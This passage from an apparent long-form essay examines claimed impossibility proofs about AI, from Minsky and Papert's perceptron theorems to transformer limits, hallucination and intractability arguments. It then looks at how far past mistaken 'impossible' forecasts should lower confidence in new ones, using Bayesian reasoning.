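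Another theorem shows that a perceptron whose tests each cover only a small region can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof uses a figure that is in two pieces and is too long for any test to cover both ends. A change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a different change at the right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. To classify the figures correctly, the perceptron must give the original a score no higher than the threshold, and each change on its own must push the score above it. Since no test covers both ends, the effects of the two changes add up. The figure with both changes therefore scores even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies it as being in one piece. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the two ends as the inputs.

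The theorem doesn't show that connectedness is hard for computers in general. In an online guide to the book's mathematics, Liu describes a small robot, also from the book, that moves around the picture and determines whether it is connected while storing only two locations. The robot works step by step, while the perceptron has to combine the results of all its local tests at once.

### The word "sterile"

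Readers took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end, but Papert (1988) wrote in *One AI or Many?* that he and Minsky had shown "something much less than this". He accepted some of the blame. He said the book had misleadingly suggested that its simple networks were the heart of the field, and he admitted to some hostility behind the research, partly because he thought money was going to misguided applications.

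Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units removed the obstacle. Rumelhart and colleagues credit them with pointing out that a network with enough hidden units, correctly connected, can produce any output from any input. The difficulty was finding the right weights. A simple learning rule always finds such weights, if they exist, for a network without hidden units, but in 1969 nobody had an equally powerful rule for networks with hidden units.

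The book's remark that many-layered networks would be "sterile" concerns this gap. In the passage, as reproduced on the quotation website Quotewise, Minsky and Papert say it is important for researchers to explain, or else reject, "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They add that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. So they presented the remark as a judgement and invited others to overturn it. Still, in a 1971 report to funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about what perceptrons with a hidden layer could compute, but that they believed it was little more than simple perceptrons could.

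That judgement was wrong. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks with hidden units. Their method compared a network's output with the correct answer, passed the error backwards to find how much each weight had contributed, and adjusted every weight slightly. This method can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though better ones exist. They had no proof that it would avoid this problem, but found in a wide range of tasks that the problem hardly mattered. Papert was unimpressed and noted that one of their networks had needed 2,232 training steps to learn the four cases of exclusive-or. The deep networks that cut errors on telephone speech by a third in 2011 were trained by the same basic method.

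Minsky and Papert proved theorems in *Perceptrons* that are still true, but the judgement they published alongside them was wrong. Papert recalled that they had worked on perceptrons for years before writing the book and should have had excellent intuitions about them. Yet they sometimes needed years to prove an intuition or discover that it was seriously flawed.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

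The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. It passes its whole input through a fixed number of layers and then produces one word. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have studied what this design can and can't compute.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and you have a written list of swaps such as "second and fifth". A person can find the ball by going down the list and keeping track of where it is. A transformer that has to answer immediately has the same number of layers whether the list contains ten swaps or ten million.

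In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a circuit with a fixed number of layers of threshold units can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. Most specialists believe that no such circuit can track shuffled cups correctly for every length of the list of swaps, but nobody has proved it. The limit on transformers therefore depends on an unproven assumption.

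The theorem also assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision, which may grow only slowly with the length of the input. It counts a network as successful only if it answers correctly for every list, however long. For any particular length, a network with enough layers can succeed by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 rounds for about a million. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can solve problems of this type if it gets a few more layers each time the input doubles in length. The same is true of deciding whether a network of points is connected, which is related to the problem the perceptron could not solve. So although the limit holds when lists can be any length, it may not matter for lists that anyone would actually write.

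Writing out intermediate steps changes the result more fundamentally. Each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it can note the ball's position after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this adds, assuming small changes to the standard design:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little.
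- If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, it can solve every problem of the same type as the cups.
- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, it can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in such a number of steps.

This helps explain why reasoning models plan better than models that answer immediately. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Minsky and Papert faced the same uncertainty about networks with hidden units in 1969. Researchers are still working out how much the written steps matter. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), for example, examines when a transformer can succeed without them.

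### Is hallucination inevitable?

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods fluently. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can eliminate this. The paper assumes that a computer could calculate both the model's answers and the correct ones, and it defines hallucination as any difference between the two, which includes mistakes in arithmetic.

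The idea behind the proof is an old technique called a diagonal argument. List all the possible models, list all the possible questions, and then invent a set of correct answers that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
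| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Invented correct answers | no | yes | no |

Given a list of models, even an endless one, a computer could calculate a set of correct answers by running each model on a different question and reversing its reply. Every model on the list would then get at least one answer wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models will inevitably hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers.

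The theorem is valid under its own definitions, but its definition of "truth" is unusual. This "truth" is constructed only to contradict the models and has no connection with subjects like geography or medicine. The theorem also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on questions that people ask.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) respond to this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suppose that only one in 10,000 of the questions people ask contains 1,000 words or more. A model that answered all of these long questions incorrectly and all shorter ones correctly would be wrong about infinitely many questions, yet a user would get a wrong answer only once in 10,000 attempts. They prove that the chance of hallucination can be made as small as anyone likes, given enough training data of good enough quality. This result also concerns what is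 possible in principle, and the data required may be more than anyone can collect.

A different reply is that a model can decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program would never state a falsehood if it answered only from a fixed, correct database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise said it didn't know. Xu and colleagues would still count "I don't know" as a failure wherever a correct answer exists, although a refusal and a false answer are very different for a patient asking about a dose.

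*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues on other grounds that hallucination is inevitable, because a model in an open world will encounter situations its past data didn't cover. This argument is close to the sceptics' claim that speech varies without limit. It is a good reason to expect some mistakes, but it applies to anyone who learns from experience and doesn't show whether the mistakes will be common.

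### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made the much bigger claim that they had proved creating a system with human-like cognition to be "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the computing time it needs grows so fast with its size that large cases cannot be solved in practice.

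Their argument imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions and can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She needs a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves appropriately a little more often than chance:

probability of an appropriate behaviour ≥ (appropriate behaviours / all possible behaviours) + a small margin

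If 10 of 1,000 possible replies are appropriate, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. This is a very low standard, so a proof that nobody can meet it would be powerful.

The proof shows that if Dr Ingenia's problem were easy, a second problem that complexity theorists have already shown to be intractable would be easy too. In that problem, someone receives a stream of examples labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether a short, fast program labels every example correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a reliable learning method, she could run it on the examples and see whether it found a program that did better than a coin toss. Since the second problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have such a method.

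*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this step. In the coin problem, the examples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. Dr Ingenia's examples come from people, and a method that learns from human behaviour doesn't have to work on scrambled data, so she could have such a method without being able to solve the coin problem. The proof shows only that no practical method can learn from every possible source, which researchers had known since the 1980s.

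Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with another task, labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test collection. The substitution works because nothing in the proof depends on the examples being human behaviour. The proof would then show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

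Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their idealised conditions make Dr Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that they may also have made her task harder by requiring her method to work on any source of examples.

He also considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out many procedures, including encrypting a message with a secret random key, and no program could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. Another person couldn't predict it either, so that failure wouldn't show that a program lacked human-like intelligence. A successful repair would need an exact description of human behaviour. It would also have to account for learning systems' built-in tendencies, which suit some kinds of data, as the networks that first did well on ImageNet suited photographs. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that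 fast learning requires a lot of prior structure, which people have in their brains and their culture.

Guerzhoy's objection looks decisive against the published proof. He acknowledges that it doesn't show that anyone can build a human-like system. No one has proved that building one is possible or impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend another claim of mathematical impossibility in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, especially in open-ended surroundings where past averages are a poor guide to the future. They reject the common replies that computers can in principle simulate any physical process and that benchmark scores keep rising. Their doubts about benchmarks have some basis, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. But their main argument works only if acting intelligently requires a model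 that captures such a complex system, and mathematics alone can't establish that. Speech comes from people too, and recognisers transcribe much of it without modelling the speaker's mind. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that transcription is a narrow task, but they would then need evidence about what wider tasks require.

### Questions to ask of an impossibility proof

These cases suggest what to check before accepting that a proof limits AI.

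- Which systems does it cover? A theorem about a transformer's single pass doesn't cover the same transformer when it writes out its steps. The diagonal argument covers every computer program, so it is no reason to prefer one design to another.
- Do they have to be exactly right? A perceptron that misjudged one picture in a million would fail Minsky and Papert's standard, but it would be good enough for most purposes.
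- Does it concern the worst case or the usual one? Guerzhoy gives the example of checking whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. This is hard in general, but there are fast methods for lists in which every condition involves only two variables.
- Can the system use tools? A language model that loses track of the ball can write a short program to follow the swaps. Tools don't escape every theorem, though. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the result of Xu and colleagues as a reason to give models outside help such as document search. That may prevent many errors, but a model with a search engine is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument applies to the combination as well.
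- Would people pass? *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies the incompleteness theorems to language models. These theorems show that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The paper accepts that human reasoning, if it is also such a system, has the same limit.

If people would fail too, the theorem may still be important, but it can't support the claim that machines will never match them.

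### Two words with one sound

The merger of "pen" and "pin" creates a limit that is easy to calculate. If a speaker with the merger says one of the words with no context, the sound is equally likely for both, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves only how often the speaker says each:

P(pen | sound) = P(pen) / (P(pen) + P(pin))

If the speaker means "pen" 60% of the time, the best strategy is to write "pen" every time, which is wrong 40% of the time. Neither the speaker's family nor an acoustic model trained on any amount of speech can do better.

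This limit passes most of the checks because it covers every possible listener, concerns an ordinary case, and gives an error rate instead of requiring perfection. But it assumes that the listener has only the sound, with no context and no chance to ask which word the speaker meant.

The limit also has little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose, generously, that one word in 200 belongs to such a pair and that context never helps. A 40% error rate on those words would add 0.2 percentage points to the speaker's overall word error rate. Metzger and colleagues found average accent gaps of at least 9 points, which is far too large for ambiguous sounds to explain.

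A proof that machines can't handle accents as well as people would have to show that no program, given the same information, could correctly transcribe accented speech that people transcribe correctly. None of the sceptics from Pierce to Fortner offered one.

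## How much past failures should count against a new claim

When nobody can prove that a task is beyond machines, people often look at how earlier claims of this kind turned out. Engineers have done many things that experts called impossible, so a forecaster may decide to give the next such claim less weight. But a list of famous mistakes can't provide the numbers needed to decide how much less.

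### The case for distrusting "impossible"

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the best-known version of this argument in an essay that EBSCO's *Clarke's three laws* dates to 1962. His first law is that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" is almost certainly right to call something possible and "very probably wrong" to call it impossible. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Clarke bases the law on Ernest Rutherford, the great nuclear physicist, who had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Clarke thought knowing too much about a subject could hold back the imagination. He put the start of old age in physics at thirty, so he wasn't entirely serious.

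Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that experts who say a technology is fifty years away often mean only that they can't see how to build it. In his view, they would feel much the same if it were two years away. He adds that experts judge difficulty by the tools they have now, although the people who solve the problem will have better ones. His examples include Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. Another is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who doubted in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and ran the first reactor in 1942.

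The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same two examples in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, and 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* repeats them. Ord's conclusion is milder than Clarke's. He thinks people should be wary of eminent scientists' confident dismissals because their record is poor, but he doesn't suggest ignoring them.

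### Aird checks the examples

In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird went through the historical cases that Ord and Yudkowsky had used. He largely agreed with both writers, but thought the cases were weaker evidence than Ord and Yudkowsky implied.

Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933. According to Ord, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. Szilard was reacting to Rutherford's remark, so the timing was no coincidence. Ord adds in a footnote that the idea may have come to Szilard somewhat later, and that Rutherford may have been hiding what he really thought. If he was, the case is a reason to be wary of public statements about dangerous technology, and it is poor evidence of what experts believe. One reader objected that a dismissal that provokes the breakthrough is still a failed forecast, and an especially embarrassing one.

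The only evidence for Wright's forecast is his own recollection of it in 1908. He made the remark once, in private, during years of work on the problem, and may just have been discouraged. Aird also checked the first and last entries in a popular list of quotations in which famous people declare flight impossible. The first appeared genuine, but for the last he found only other pages repeating it without a source.

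Aird mainly objects to how people chose the cases. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted to make similar points and drew on the same handful of stories. Failed dismissals are much more likely than correct ones to end up in a book, which creates a selection effect. If experts had made 10,000 forecasts about technology and were right about 99% of them, someone looking for failures would still have 100 to choose from. Aird concludes that finding four striking failures is almost as likely if experts are usually right as if they are usually wrong.

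Correct dismissals rarely make good stories, so people seldom cite them as evidence that experts forecast well. Physicists have been right for centuries to reject perpetual motion machines, and scientists were right to doubt that the entertainer Uri Geller bent spoons with his mind.

Aird accepts that the famous cases still show an expert calling something impossible doesn't settle the matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that even hand-picked examples can set a minimum for how often such surprises happen. If history contains about 100 technologies as important as the aeroplane and nuclear weapons, then at least two in 100 took almost the whole world by surprise. That is a fair argument, but 2% is a low minimum, and the argument doesn't cover what experts had said about the other 98.

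### Fermi's 10%

*Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Szilard's later account of the conversation with Fermi, taken from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, he said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons, and then perhaps a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

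Retellings often leave out Fermi's 10% estimate. 80,000 Hours, for example, gives only the words "remote possibility", which most people would take to mean much less than 10%. Yudkowsky has described Fermi as 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, which is equivalent to the 10% estimate but sounds far more dismissive. It also isn't certain what the 10% referred to. If Fermi meant only the release of neutrons, his probability for a chain reaction must have been lower.

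If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, that forecast gets a very bad Brier score. But a forecaster who gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each should expect about one of them to happen. To tell whether Fermi was too pessimistic, we would need many of his other forecasts, collected without favouring the failures.

We can also judge Fermi's estimate by his reasons for it. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that 10% was too low, because nothing in the physics of the time counted against a chain reaction. Showing that one was impossible would have required discovering a new fact about nature. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi had made the number up while playing the role of a sober senior scientist.

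Yudkowsky partly withdrew this criticism in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, a follow-up from the same year. Readers had persuaded him that every practical route to a nuclear weapon may have depended on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. If there had been much less of it on Earth, nuclear weapons might have been almost impossible to build. Fermi's caution might therefore have been reasonable, although Yudkowsky still couldn't see why the figure should be 10% instead of 2% or 50%.

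Fermi's case is better evidence of bad communication than of bad forecasting. A commenter on Aird's post pointed out that the difference may not matter much to the public, since people who hear "remote" will prepare no better than if the expert had been wrong. But bad communication is easier to fix, as Rabi did by asking for a number.

### Why every settled "never" is a failure

Suppose ten experts each name a different task and say that machines will never do it. Fifty years later machines can do four of the tasks, so four of the claims are false. The other six are still open, because a machine might yet do any of those tasks. If we count only the settled claims, the experts were wrong four times out of four.

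This would happen however good the experts were, because one success disproves an undated "never" but no number of years without a success can prove it. Only a proof, or a law of nature as secure as the conservation of energy, could show that the expert was right.

By contrast, settled claims that something is possible are nearly all successes, because an engineer can prove such a claim by doing the thing, while decades of failed attempts don't disprove it. According to Clarke's law, scientists are almost always right when they call something possible and usually wrong when they call it impossible. Anyone who counted settled claims with no deadline would find this pattern even if scientists had no foresight.

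A prediction with a date avoids this problem because it can turn out to be right. If the ten experts had said "not within 20 years", and machines had learned two of the tasks by then, the experts would have been wrong two times out of ten. A claim about a single method can also turn out to be right, because someone can test that method.

### Optimists failed too

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the largest early attempt to collect predictions about AI systematically. It used 257 predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

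The experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them had to be badly wrong. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. That range is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem important, yet they may have retired by the time the date arrives. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They found that the data did not support the popular joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

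By 2012, the dates in 15 of the predictions had passed without human-level AI. This doesn't show that such forecasts always fail. Like the settled "nevers", any forecast that had come due by then had to be wrong, because no machine yet had human-level intelligence.

Muehlhauser found a further problem in 65 forecasts from a collection that began with the same search. About 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The organisation behind the search had ties to the futurists, and he thought searchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. He therefore advised against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern of dates.

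Muehlhauser also read the famous early predictions in context. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon added that people would keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. This makes Simon's forecast about jobs less extreme, but his claim about capability was still false in 1980.

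Simon's forecast for computer chess was thirty years too early, and Dreyfus was too pessimistic about chess programs. Chess could therefore appear in a list of either overly optimistic or overly pessimistic predictions.

Optimists get misquoted too. In 1970 *Life* magazine credited Marvin Minsky with a forecast of human-level AI in under a decade. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways, since it gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Muehlhauser thinks the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people often exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next few decades, partly because they remembered the earlier failures.

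In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked in a survey when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. The survey is more useful than a list of quotations because it recorded everybody's answer. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. By 1992 the first group had been wrong and the rest had been right to expect a longer wait, so a rule of distrusting the more sceptical experts would have given the wrong answer over those 20 years.

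Technology forecasts in general have a mixed record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel of judges thought fewer than half had arrived in time. For computers and communications the figure was about 80%, which suggests that a failure rate from one field may not apply to another. The judges had to interpret some vague entries, but Kahn and Wiener had fixed the list and the deadline in advance, so nobody could pick out only the hits or the misses. Their overall record is far worse than "almost certainly right", Clarke's verdict on claims of possibility.

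### Putting numbers on the discount

Bayes' rule, which speech recognisers use to infer words from sounds, also shows how much weight to give an expert's claim that something is impossible. As an invented example, suppose machines acquire 100 of 200 proposed abilities over 20 years. At the start, experts had called 30 of those 100 impossible, along with 70 of the 100 that machines did not acquire.

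Before hearing from the experts, a forecaster would give each ability an even chance. After hearing "impossible", the forecaster multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates:

new odds = old odds × P("impossible" if it arrives) / P("impossible" if it doesn't)

new odds = 1/1 × 0.30/0.70 = 3/7

Odds of 3 to 7 are a probability of 30%, so the experts' verdict should lower the forecast from 50% to 30%. It was sensible to listen to them even though they were wrong in 30 of the 100 cases where they said "impossible", which is enough errors to fill a book.

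The result depends heavily on the two rates:

| Experts say "impossible" when the ability arrives | Experts say "impossible" when it doesn't | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |

Yudkowsky's explanation, taken strictly, belongs in the row with two equal rates. If experts feel and say the same thing whether a breakthrough is near or far, their "impossible" is no evidence either way, and the forecast stays at 50%. The explanation therefore justifies ignoring the experts without giving any reason to think the ability is coming.

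Starting from even odds, Clarke's law would hold only if the last row were true, meaning that experts called something impossible nine times as often when it was about to arrive as when it wasn't. Anyone could then forecast very well by believing the opposite of what they said. Some experts may have been that bad on some subjects, but it would be strange if knowing more about a subject generally made people's forecasts that bad.

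The starting probability matters as well. With the rates of 30% and 70%, a forecaster who began at 80% would end at 63%, and one who began at 10% would end at about 4.5%. So two people who agree on how reliable experts are can still disagree about the new claim.

A list of failures contains only the 30 wrong dismissals. It leaves out the 70 correct dismissals and the 70 abilities that arrived without any expert having called them impossible. Without those numbers, nobody can work out either rate. The same 30 failures would mean that experts' dismissals were wrong one time in ten if they had also made 270 correct ones, and three times in four if they had made only ten correct ones. A longer list doesn't help unless somebody also counts the other cases. The ASRU polls come closer to what is needed because they recorded the respondents who gave dates as well as those who said "never".

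A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Multiplying the odds by 3/7 for each of three experts would lower an even chance to about 7%, but that is right only if the experts reached their conclusions independently. Pierce, Levinson and Fortner all relied on the same argument about meaning, so a forecaster in 2010 should have treated their views as little more than one expert's opinion.

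### What to ask instead

Since nobody has good failure rates for claims about AI, forecasters recommend looking closely at the claim itself. Armstrong and Sotala suggest restating it so that it can be checked, then finding the assumptions behind it. They warn against weakening a claim one likes or stretching a claim one dislikes. For a non-expert's prediction, they suggest imagining that it came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, and asking whether the argument still seems convincing.

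The reasons given for a claim matter more than the speaker's confidence. Muehlhauser compared two early sceptics, Mortimer Taube and Hubert Dreyfus, who both thought AI researchers were on the wrong track. Taube argued from the incompleteness theorems without explaining why they would limit a machine but not a brain, and Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive. He thought Dreyfus's detailed criticism of 1960s AI programs would have convinced him at the time, though he admits he can't be sure, since he read it knowing how things had turned out.

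Anyone making a claim should also state which methods and conditions it covers. In the discussion under *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, readers cited a theory that crystals one atom thick would be unstable. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The theory was correct for an endless, unsupported sheet, but engineers can put a small piece on a backing.

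Experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, according to research that Armstrong and Sotala summarise. People forecasting human-level AI have neither advantage, though those forecasting next year's systems at least get quick feedback. Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered much more tentatively than before. One said that no system would score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. That prediction can be checked because it specifies a test, a score and a deadline.

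### Will AI speed up its own development?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology and will change the world over decades, as electricity did. The AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It expects this to make present-day arguments about what AI "can't possibly do" irrelevant.

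Both sides can cite the other's failed predictions. The mathematician I. J. Good forecast this kind of loop in 1959, and in 1962 he guessed that it would happen in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. AI Futures can answer with a long list of things that sceptics wrongly said computers would never do. Neither set of failures gives a failure rate, and Good's argument was very different from today's. He thought that once engineers could build a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one like a human baby at greater cost. The failure of that argument is weak evidence against a forecast that starts from systems that already write computer programs.

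The reasons behind a new claim are more useful for judging it than past failures are. AI Futures thinks that when AI does most of the research, each improvement will make the next one come faster. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of what AI needs to learn comes from use in the real world, which takes time, and that companies and public bodies change slowly. These arguments are partly about different things, since AI could improve very quickly in a laboratory while hospitals and courts take decades to use it.

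AI Futures has given a date, so we should know by 2035 whether its forecast was right. A forecast of "slow" change needs a date too, and both sides need to agree on a measure. They could track how long developers take to achieve a given improvement as AI takes over more of the research. If AI did nearly all the work and that time stayed the same, because experiments and computing power still limited progress, the sceptics would be right about the loop. If the time fell sharply from one generation of systems to the next, AI Futures would be right about it, even if offices and hospitals had hardly changed.
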